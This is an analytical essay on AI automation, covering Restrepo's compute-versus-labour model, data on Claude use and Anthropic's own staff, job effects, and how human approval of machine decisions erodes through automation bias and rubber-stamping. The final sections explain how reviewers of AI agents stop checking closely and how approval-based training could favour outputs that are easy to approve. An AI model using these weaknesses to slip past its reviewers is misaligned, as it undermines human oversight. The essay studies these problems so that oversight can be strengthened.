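Restrepo measures the computing capacity of both people and computers in operations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10^16 to 10^18, so eight billion brains have a combined capacity of 8 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^27. Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10^21. By these figures, people have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of computers, which would have to double roughly 16 to 23 times to match it.

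In the model, labour could then receive at most half of national income. One more doubling of compute would lower that limit to a third, and seven doublings would lower it to less than 1%.

The figure for computers comes from early 2023 and is already out of date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google has the equivalent of about 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world total of about 20 million. An H100 can perform around 2 × 10^15 simple operations a second, so together they could perform about 4 × 10^22, which leaves some 11 to 18 doublings. The comparison is rough because the two estimates may not count quite the same kind of operation.

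If computing power doubled every year, machines would catch up in 11 to 18 years. OpenAI's computing power has grown faster than that, roughly quadrupling in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But the leading labs' computing power has grown faster than the world total, partly because they have taken a larger share of it. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* warns that speeding up chip production enough to sustain the labs' pace would require dramatic economic changes.

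The biggest omission from this calculation is software. The model depends on how much compute it takes to replace a person's work, and the brain's raw speed is only a stand-in for that. Some tasks, such as checking an invoice, don't require as much compute as a whole brain. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a response to Restrepo, cites an estimate that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. That is equivalent to more than 14 doublings of compute, which exceeds the lower estimate of 11.

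The count also includes children, retired people and everyone who is asleep, so machines may replace most paid work well before they match human brains in operations per second. But it leaves out the robots, electricity and raw materials that machines need for physical work, any of which could delay the replacement until well after that point.

### Would workers gain?

Thompson and colleagues doubt Restrepo's conclusion that workers as a group would benefit. Restrepo compares an economy with AGI to one with no computer automation, but today's workers already use computers and earn more because of them. Going from partial to full automation could still make them poorer. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas gives the example of warehouse workers, whose jobs became easier to get and paid less once software managed the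 stock.

They also question whether people would be paid what their work was worth if the owners of AI had overwhelming political power. Restrepo's wage result assumes a competitive market, so we can infer very little from it about a society in which a few companies could set the rules.

Another objection is that doubling labour and compute might not double output, because rare earth minerals or other materials could run short. People also want different things as they get richer, such as more healthcare and education. Some want satisfying work for its own sake, and full automation could take that away.

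Compute may not keep growing either. Ordinary processors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Graphics chips, which most AI uses, have kept improving for longer, but Thompson and colleagues expect them to meet the same physical limits. If computing stopped getting cheaper, firms might never find it worth building enough to replace everybody, and the labour share could settle well above zero. This is probably the most serious threat to Restrepo's result, which depends on compute continuing to grow.

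*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a different lasting bottleneck, the need for people to check that AI systems have done what was wanted. Without enough checking, AI agents could produce a lot of work that looks valuable and isn't. Restrepo would presumably count checking as one more task for machines. That may be right for finding errors, but a machine can't determine what people wanted without somehow learning it from them.

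### Paying for a person

Some services might stay human because customers want a person to provide them. Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector and counts nursing, teaching, therapy, hospitality and live performance in it. Starbucks tried making coffee with fewer workers and more machines, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop.

As people get richer, they tend to spend a larger share of their income on such things. In 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and the gap was much wider for eating out, entertainment and education. Imas and a colleague also asked people to bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a human, but only 21% if AI had helped to make it. People seem to value exclusivity and to doubt that anything made with AI can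 be exclusive.

Restrepo replies that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch. Would a patient still insist on a human therapist if a machine were as good as the world's best therapists combined, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired? Would parents keep a sick child from a better doctor because it was a machine?

This argument is persuasive for medicine, where most people care mainly about getting well, but much less so for sport. Thompson and colleagues point out that people watch athletes partly for the human struggle, which a faster machine does not supply. They add that the economy could keep growing without limit even if some human services, including sport, stayed irreplaceable.

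Irreplaceable services could still make a big difference to wages. Restrepo's cap on pay for supplementary work applies only if a machine could replace that work at some price, so there is no cap if customers reject every machine substitute. The economist Philip Trammell argues in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* that even a very mild preference for human-made goods could keep the labour share high. The number of machines per person can keep growing, but there is at most one worker per person. Once machine-made goods are plentiful enough, doubling their number may more than halve the value of one more. Total spending on them would then fall, and people would spend more of their money on each other's work. This applies the weak-link argument to what people want instead of how firms produce it.

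Trammell, however, is sceptical of Imas's evidence. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell notes that the rich have bought more human service than the poor since the Dark Ages, and that people are now hundreds of times richer, yet they spend almost none of their income on human performers. Inventors kept coming up with other things to buy. AI could speed up such invention, so the spending habits of today's billionaires may be a poor guide to how a richer society would spend. Imas claims only that the labour share may well fall, but not to zero.

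### Paid, but not needed

Human service could keep many people in work, but it would not make them necessary in the way that farmers and power engineers are now. Restrepo writes that if half of all workers stopped working tomorrow, today's economy would collapse, while in the AGI economy "we would not be missed". Waiters in that economy could be well paid and popular, but nobody would go hungry if they went on strike. Losing the leverage that comes from being necessary could matter politically even if nobody lost a job.

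A labour share near zero does not by itself make most people poor either. In the example with 100 people and 9,900 units of compute, each person earns one unit in wages and the owners of compute receive the other 9,900 units of income. If everyone owns an equal part of the compute, each person receives 100 units in total. If ten people own all of it, they receive 991 each and the other 90 receive one each. The labour share is 1% in both cases. Restrepo suggests taxing the gains to pay a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource like land and sharing the returns.

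Ownership is currently concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Millions of people own shares in these companies, directly or through pension funds, but most have almost no say in how the companies use their chips.

Owning compute is also different from directing it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use. A pension fund could own the chips, an AI company could rent them, and an AI system could decide what to do with them. *Don't write off human labor yet* argues that human work will last only if people's preferences, rather than machines', continue to determine what the economy produces. We can't determine from Restrepo's model whether they will. It includes decision-making among the bottlenecks that machines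 take over, but deciding how to run a power grid is different from deciding what the power is for.

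## How much work and decision-making has AI taken over so far?

By late 2026, AI had taken over a large part of the work at a few technology companies and much less elsewhere. How much it seems to have taken over depends on whether you measure what AI could do, what people use it for, how much of that work they delegate to it, or what has happened to jobs. People often cite one of these measures as if the others followed from it.

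### What AI could do, and what people use it for

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory are economists at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In March 2026 they published a comparison of what language models could do in each occupation with what people used Claude for. To measure what the models could do, they used an existing scale that gives a task full marks if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and half marks if the model would need extra software to do so. Computing and mathematical jobs score 94% on this scale, and office and administrative jobs 90%.

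People actually used AI for far less of the work, and The Decoder concluded that AI was nowhere near its theoretical potential to disrupt jobs. Even the 94% figure isn't a forecast of replacement, because a programmer who finishes a task in half the time is still doing the task.

AI use is broad but uneven. By February 2026, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of occupations, according to Anthropic (2026). A few enthusiasts in an occupation may account for most of that use, so the figure doesn't show that half of all workers use Claude for a quarter of their work.

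Anthropic began surveying Claude users in April 2026 and linked about 9,700 people's answers to records of how they used it. They tended to think AI could do more of their work than the usage records for their occupations suggested, and over a third expected it to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. But about 30% of them had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, so their answers don't represent the average employee's views.

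### How much of the use is delegation?

The Anthropic Economic Index is Anthropic's series of reports on how people use Claude. For the edition covering 5 to 12 February 2026, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from its chat product, Claude.ai, and its API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products and workflows. Software then matched the conversations to a standard list of occupational tasks and sorted them by how the person and Claude worked together. The researchers did not see individual transcripts.

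Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if Claude completes the task with little or no input from the user. This includes plain instructions, such as "translate this document", and exchanges in which the user mainly sends back corrections. Augmentation covers conversations in which the user develops the work with Claude, asks it to check something or tries to learn. The boundary is debatable. Asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual counts as automation, although the user has stayed involved by reading the draft and asking for a change.

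*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues) found that about 77% of business use through Anthropic's API in August 2025 was automation. Automation had also become more common in chat. McCrory told reporters that Anthropic didn't know whether this was because the models had improved or because people had become more willing to delegate (Claims Journal, 2025).

The split then shifted toward augmentation. By November 2025, augmentation made up 52% of chat conversations, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. In February 2026, augmentation rose slightly again in chat, and automation fell sharply in the API.

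The automated share of API work probably fell partly because programmers were moving from the chat product to Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes and runs software with much less supervision, and which appears in the API data. The fall therefore doesn't show that people were taking work back. As an invented example, suppose that the API handles 100 jobs, 80 of them automated. Another 50 coding jobs then move from chat, where 20 of them were automated, to Claude Code, where 30 are. The automated share of API work falls from 80% to about 73%, even though the coding has become more automated. Claude Code also splits a job into many small requests, which Anthropic's software labels as separate tasks, so the tool's design affects the count too.

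In chat, the small rise in augmentation came from people checking things and learning. Many casual users were joining at the time. Personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total between November and February, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because some students were on holiday.

Some business uses of AI were becoming more automated. The share of API traffic used for automated sales outreach at least doubled in three months, as did the share used for monitoring markets and proposing specific investments.

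By spring 2026 Anthropic was also rating how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in the chat products for 26 of the 31 kinds of output compared, and the average difference was 0.37 points. About two thirds of that difference came from people handing over more of the work on the same kind of task. To produce a blog post, for instance, a typical chat conversation took 13 rounds, while the typical Claude Code user wrote a single prompt.

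The difference shrank but did not disappear when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. People therefore seem to delegate more partly because of the product they are using, and not only because they trust the AI more. In the February data, people who had used Claude for at least six months were less likely than newer users to hand over a task with a plain instruction, and more likely to work through it with Claude. Selection may explain some of this, since people who had a bad time with Claude had probably stopped using it by then.

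### Anthropic's own staff

Anthropic has handed an unusually large part of its own work to AI. In an August 2025 company survey, its engineers and researchers reported using Claude in 60% of their work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) covers what happened next, using staff records, usage data, measures of output, surveys and 17 interviews.

In this study, Anthropic is reporting on its own product. Two of the four researchers work for the company, which released the study as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic has an interest in showing that Claude gets a lot done, although some findings are not especially flattering.

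In March 2026, AI agents at Anthropic worked more hours than its employees for the first time. By August, agents were working six hours for every human hour, and Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* gives a ratio of 19 to one for the research organisations. The March and August figures aren't directly comparable. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* explains that the March total included agents that run on their own, while the August ratio covers only those that an employee directs. Including both kinds would make the August ratio higher.

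These ratios do not mean that agents did six times as much work as people. An agent may spend an hour on something that would take an engineer a few minutes, or the reverse, and one engineer can run several agents at once. According to Astera's *В Anthropic доля начинающих технических специалистов снизилась до 9%*, the study includes a warning against treating an agent's hours as equal to a person's.

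Output per person also rose. Between December 2025 and May 2026, code changes per engineer grew about fivefold and contracts processed per legal employee roughly tripled, while invoices per accounts-payable employee grew only 1.4-fold. Wilmers and colleagues also compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not, and found that the adopters' code output rose sharply after they adopted them. This comparison is better evidence than the company-wide totals, but engineers who had a lot of code to write may have been the most eager to adopt the agents. The researchers acknowledge that more code isn't necessarily better code.

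AI agents spent about 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The agents are also bad at judging what is urgent. An engineer complained that their minor requests sound as urgent as their serious problems, comparing the two to wanting a "juice box" opened and having a cut, bleeding finger.

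*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) estimates how long employees would need to read everything their agents produce in a week, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

| Department | Hours to read one week of output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

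At that reading speed, 424 hours comes to more than six million words per person. A week has only 168 hours, so engineers must be leaving most of this text unread. They don't need to read all of it, just as a manager doesn't read every note the staff write, but it is unclear whether they can properly check the parts they do read.

Employees have responded by managing their agents, which the study calls "meta-work". Meta-work grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Some employees write performance reviews for agents. Others have set up agents to sort requests from other agents or review their output, which saves the employees' attention but adds another layer of AI between them and the work.

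The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. The company's growth explains some of this, but the increase was still 16% for technical staff who don't manage anyone. One explanation is that people spend more of their time deciding what to do and coordinating with each other, while the agents write the code. If so, the extra meetings are a mildly encouraging sign that people still direct the work.

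The clearest change in employment is among junior staff. From early 2025 to mid-2026, they fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires and from 21% to 14% of all employees in technical departments. In an April 2026 survey, about one in three managers in machine learning, and one in five in software engineering, reported that AI had reduced their hiring.

The number of junior technical employees may still have grown. Anthropic tripled in size in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, and technical staff fell only from 61% to 56% of the total. If the juniors' share of technical staff dropped by a third over roughly the same period, the company would have about 1.8 times as many of them as before. A company that wasn't growing would have to reduce its junior staff to make the same change. The study also can't separate the effect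 of AI from the effects of the company's growth and changing priorities.

### Other companies

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) described 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, including law firms, hedge funds, dental groups and a trucking company. Few of the companies had laid people off, but many had hired less.

Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reports that only two companies said AI had completely eliminated a role and put somebody out of a job. About two thirds said it had led them to hire fewer people than they otherwise would have. Ten had hired more people because of AI, mostly to install and support it, and nine had cut contracted work, such as outsourced programming and customer support. Five had pushed out employees who refused to use AI tools.

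Interviewees described in detail 100 internal tools they had built with AI. Eighty automated work that people had done by hand, and the other 20 replaced software the company used to buy. Some uses of AI took no work from anybody. At one dental office, for example, an AI agent answers late-night calls that used to go to voicemail.

Anthropic chose the companies for variety, so these numbers don't describe American business as a whole. All 58 were also its customers, and managers may find it easier to tell a supplier that they held off on hiring than that they laid people off.

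Two of Anthropic's competitors have published figures on their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers research tasks that staff gave to agents and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimates that the agents completed 46% of these tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Staff presumably hand over the tasks they expect to go well, so the agents would probably do worse on a random selection of OpenAI's research tasks.

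At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code by October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. How far AI has taken over programming there therefore depends on whether we count the code it writes or the changes it completes without human help.

### What has happened to jobs?

The best-known evidence that AI has taken work away from people comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors. They used millions of American payroll records to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the others, while employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady.

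Technology companies were also cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and higher interest rates made expansion more expensive. Brynjolfsson and co-authors tried to account for this by comparing workers within the same firm, since a firm in trouble should cut AI-exposed and unexposed jobs alike. That helps, but it doesn't rule out other reasons for a firm to want fewer junior programmers in particular.

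Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and linked their answers to official registers of pay and hours. Many of the workers used chatbots, but neither their earnings nor their working hours had measurably changed. The data ended in 2024, before coding agents became common, so the study is good evidence about chatbots but weak evidence about later AI tools.

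The two results can both be true. The Danish average covers workers of all ages who already had jobs, so it would barely change if only people trying to get their first job were affected.

Later American evidence fits this reading, though not conclusively. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release, as TechInformed reported. They found that hiring of 22-to-25-year-olds into those occupations had slowed by about 14%, but the result was barely statistically significant. In July 2026 McCrory reviewed 18 months of Anthropic's research and still saw no significant effect on the American labour market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people, according to Fortune (2026). Also in June, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, where McCrory works, had argued that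 large and lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

Hiring can fall for some time without any layoffs. A firm with 1,000 employees might lose 100 of them every year and normally replace them all. If AI lets it hire only 60 one year, nobody loses a job and the firm shrinks by just 4%, but 40% of the openings disappear. Some of the applicants will find work elsewhere or go back to college, and those who stop looking for work will not count as unemployed.

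The loss of junior jobs may matter more to who is in charge than its size suggests. Hochstein points out that if an industry stops hiring junior engineers, it will eventually run out of senior ones. Managers at Anthropic now look for judgment and the ability to work independently, which engineers have usually developed over years of doing the simpler tasks that agents now do.

### An AI minister and a prime minister with a chatbot

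Governments have also begun to use AI, though the job titles they give it can be misleading. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement, the awarding of state contracts. He promised that public tenders would become completely free of corruption.

Diella had started earlier that year as a virtual assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain official documents. Rama said the ministries would hand over decisions about tenders to it step by step. The decree that accompanied the appointment made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so legally a person still held the office. Reuters reported at the time that the government had given no details about human oversight. In September 2025, Albania therefore had a working assistant and only a plan to let it judge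 bids.

Even if Diella eventually chose every winning bid, people would still have to decide whether to build a road or a hospital, how much to spend, and how to weigh price against quality. Officials can often favour a particular company by writing requirements that only that company meets, and they could still do this if the judge of bids were incorruptible.

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri that he often used AI tools such as ChatGPT for a second opinion, for example on what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. Unlike Diella, these tools had no title, and they decided nothing. They may still have influenced what a government wanted more than Diella did, because Kristersson consulted them before deciding. Outsiders cannot tell how much difference they made.

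### What hours and lines of code leave out

None of these figures shows who chose the aims. Two companies could each have agents working six hours for every human hour. In one, the staff decide which products to build and drop the ones that turn out badly. In the other, agents study the sales data, propose the next product and build it once somebody clicks "approve". Both companies have the same ratio, and they may well have the same number of code changes and the same amount of time that agents spend waiting for a person.

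The 80% of session time that Anthropic's agents spend waiting is just as hard to interpret. The agents may be unable to get far without human judgment, or they may only need a routine approval that nobody is available to give. To tell which, a researcher would need to know who proposed each piece of work, how often people rejected or redirected it, and whether they could have stopped it without bringing the company to a halt.

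Claims about how much code AI writes also tend to lose their qualifications when repeated. Amodei said that Claude was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic, then moments later narrowed the claim to some of the company's teams, which most of the coverage left out, according to The State of AI. Even an accurate 90% figure would measure only how much of the code AI wrote, not who decided it should be written.

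People who lose a task to AI can also gain more say over the result. A product design team at Anthropic used to write short pieces of text for the company's website, including the greetings that users see when they open Claude. In spring 2026 the team began using AI to write them, and its members moved on to writing instructions for Claude and tests of its performance. Counted by tasks, the team lost work to AI, but it now helps determine how Claude behaves with everyone who uses it.

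## When does human approval of a machine's decision stop being control?

Companies and governments often respond to worries about automation by promising that a person will have to approve the machine's decisions. Approval gives that person control only if they would notice a bad decision and be able and willing to stop it.

To control a decision, an approver needs time to look at the case, information about it beyond the machine's own answer, the competence to judge it, and the authority to refuse. Refusing also has to be easy. A claims handler who must write a page of reasons for every refusal, and none for an approval, will soon learn not to refuse, despite having the authority to do so.

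### The arithmetic of a signature

A reviewer who must review 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has 14.4 seconds for each, without breaks. With 20,000 decisions, the reviewer has 1.4 seconds for each. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer catches half of its errors, the reviewer approves 10 bad decisions a day in the first case and 100 in the second. The second number is probably too low, since few people can check a decision as well in 1.4 seconds as in 14.

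Hiring more reviewers would help, but it is expensive, and the firm was hoping to save on wages. If a proper check takes six minutes, one person can do 80 in an eight-hour day, so 2,000 decisions a day need 25 people and 20,000 need 250.

Reviewers also refuse correct decisions by mistake. If this one refuses 2% of the 1,980 correct decisions, it will make about 40 mistaken refusals a day while catching 10 errors. Four out of five refusals would be wrong, and a manager who looked at the record might reasonably tell the reviewer to refuse less often.

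Letting the review lapse as machines improve is defensible, but it means nobody in that office controls the decisions any more. With an error rate of 0.1%, only two bad decisions a day get through even if the reviewer catches nothing, so customers are better off than they were with the worse machine and the more alert reviewer. But if a software update raises the error rate to 5%, the reviewer will sign 100 bad decisions a day.

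### 1.2 seconds a claim

Over two months in 2022, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reviewed. That comes to 100 hours of doctors' time. One doctor refused 121,000 claims.

Cigna's PXDX system is older and simpler than modern AI. It checks the tests and procedures on a claim against a list of those Cigna accepts for the diagnosis, and flags any mismatch. Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so Cigna's doctors signed the refusals in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said.

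These doctors had the training to judge the claims and the formal authority to pay them, but they lacked the time. Former employees said the doctors did not see the patients' records, so even with more time they would have had little information to judge by. Every month Cigna sent them a scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, said that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. Under the older process, refusing a claim could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests on the list, so it was often cheaper to pay.

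Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and said nobody lost care because the reviews took place after treatment. It declined to give further details. Speed is a fair reason to automate payments, since few patients would object to a computer that pays them at once, but it doesn't explain what a doctor could contribute to a refusal in 1.2 seconds.

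Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5% would. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals would go unchallenged. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had found a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although finding one would have required a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

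### Why people accept wrong answers

Slowing the doctors down might not have been enough. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and discount evidence against it, appears even in experiments where people have time to think.

Sánchez (2026) reviews the medical evidence in *Augmentation or erosion?*. In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. No real system is wrong this often, and no patient's health depended on the answers, so the drop in a hospital could be much smaller.

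A machine's failure to flag a problem can also mislead people. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service looked at cases in which an AI system had missed a cancer. They found a median of 71% of these cancers when working alone, but only 39% when using the AI.

People trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included such training. Half could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT-4o on six written cases. The other half could consult advice that the researchers had altered to include errors in three of the six. The second group scored 14 percentage points lower after adjustment. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial doesn't show whether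 untrained doctors would have done even worse.

An approver also needs to recognise when they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions and a model for which the advice was nearly always wrong. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it. In a later experiment, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised the average confidence rating from about 30 to 76. An approver this sure of a wrong answer would not send the case to a colleague for a closer look.

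Paying people to be careful had a limited effect. When a right answer earned ten cents and a wrong one cost ten cents, the AI group in that experiment got 17% right instead of 10%, but still almost never said "I don't know". *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent benefit from bonuses among 2,784 people who checked an AI system's readings of carbon emissions in company reports. People let more errors through when they had to make the extra effort of supplying the correction themselves. People sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

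The extra work is a small penalty for refusing, and in a real workplace the penalty may be larger. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University of London, imagined an expert having to defend the decision to overrule an AI after something had gone wrong. He suggested that simply agreeing with the AI might seem less risky.

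But people also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation. Medical Economics reports that roughly three quarters of studies on the subject find such distrust of algorithms, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. In a trial that Sánchez describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases, and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors who had access to it must have left much good advice unused.

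People need to be able to tell which of a machine's decisions to refuse. Telling them to trust machines less will not solve the problem, because they would also refuse more correct decisions. Wrong decisions are easier to spot in some tasks than in others. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and the reading work fell by 44%. A radiologist can check a suspicious spot by looking at it, whereas a doctor who receives a finished diagnosis has to repeat most of the reasoning to check it. Sánchez suggests this may explain the difference, though nobody has tested it directly.

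### Losing the skill to check

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that engineers automate whatever they can in factories and aircraft and leave the rest, usually including emergencies, to the operators who monitor the automation. Those operators then need more skill than before but get less practice.

People also cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens, even if they are highly motivated. Making operators write a log doesn't fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge's deeper objection was that the company installed the computer because it made better decisions than the operator, and then gave the operator the "impossible task" of judging whether its decisions were right.

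The best-known recent evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to spot polyps. From then on, the doctors used AI in some examinations but not in others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

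If the AI caused this, about one patient in 17 left with an adenoma that the doctor would previously have found. But the study was not randomised. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients differed between the two periods and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that the number of examinations had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. They might instead have got into the habit of waiting for the AI to point out adenomas, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

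A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then found polyps in 36.3% of examinations afterwards, which was not significantly different from their original rate. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, reaches a similarly reassuring conclusion from another study.

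So the Polish result is weak evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse, but it is a reason to keep measuring. Neither study provides much evidence about Bainbridge's longer-term concern. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills. Even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, and nobody has yet studied doctors who never worked without AI.

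### Approving agents

AI agents make all of this harder, because they take many steps and ask for permission along the way. Anthropic's engineers are an extreme case, since their agents write far more than the engineers could read. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who approve agents' requests all day get worse at it. They stop paying close attention and lose track of what the agent is doing. Some experienced programmers come to treat the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do.

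Approval may also create a feedback loop, even if no developer intends it. Developers use approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may train later versions on it. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the training will favour smooth summaries and simple-looking plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

This is an argument for a position, and it relies a good deal on older automation research and users' self-reports. The Norwegian result is a reason to doubt that decline is inevitable. But an endoscopist using AI still steers the instrument and watches the screen throughout, while someone who approves an agent's requests may do none of the underlying work.

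Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to treat the reviewer's attention as scarce. Reviewers would write down their own view before seeing the machine's, approve related actions in batches, take enforced breaks, and regularly do the task without AI. Employers would drop targets that reward speed, bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it, and plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

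Planted errors are probably the most useful of these, because without them an employer can't tell how many errors reviewers catch. A low refusal rate may mean that the machine is excellent or that the reviewer is inattentive. If the employer plants 20 errors and the reviewer finds 10, the catch rate is about half. Bainbridge warned, though, that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators stop trusting it. Mitchell and colleagues themselves caution that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes.

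The more thorough remedies are too slow to apply to every decision. Forming an independent view means doing the whole task, which takes six minutes a case. In half a day, a reviewer could do this for 40 of the 2,000 daily decisions. With a 1% error rate, those 40 would contain an error only about one day in three. Over a month of 20 working days, the reviewer would judge 800 cases independently and see about eight errors. That would give the reviewer a rough idea of how well the machine is doing and some practice at the work.

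Technology may help people decide which machine advice to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors consulted advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in three of six cases. Some doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw only the advice. This is encouraging, although they now depended on the other models to identify which advice needed scrutiny.

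*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people cannot approve every action an agent takes. It recommends requiring human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and reversible an action is, and relaxing this requirement for agents that prove reliable. Ten careful approvals a day probably give a person more control than 2,000 quick ones, if the ten include the important cases.

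### Control without a signature

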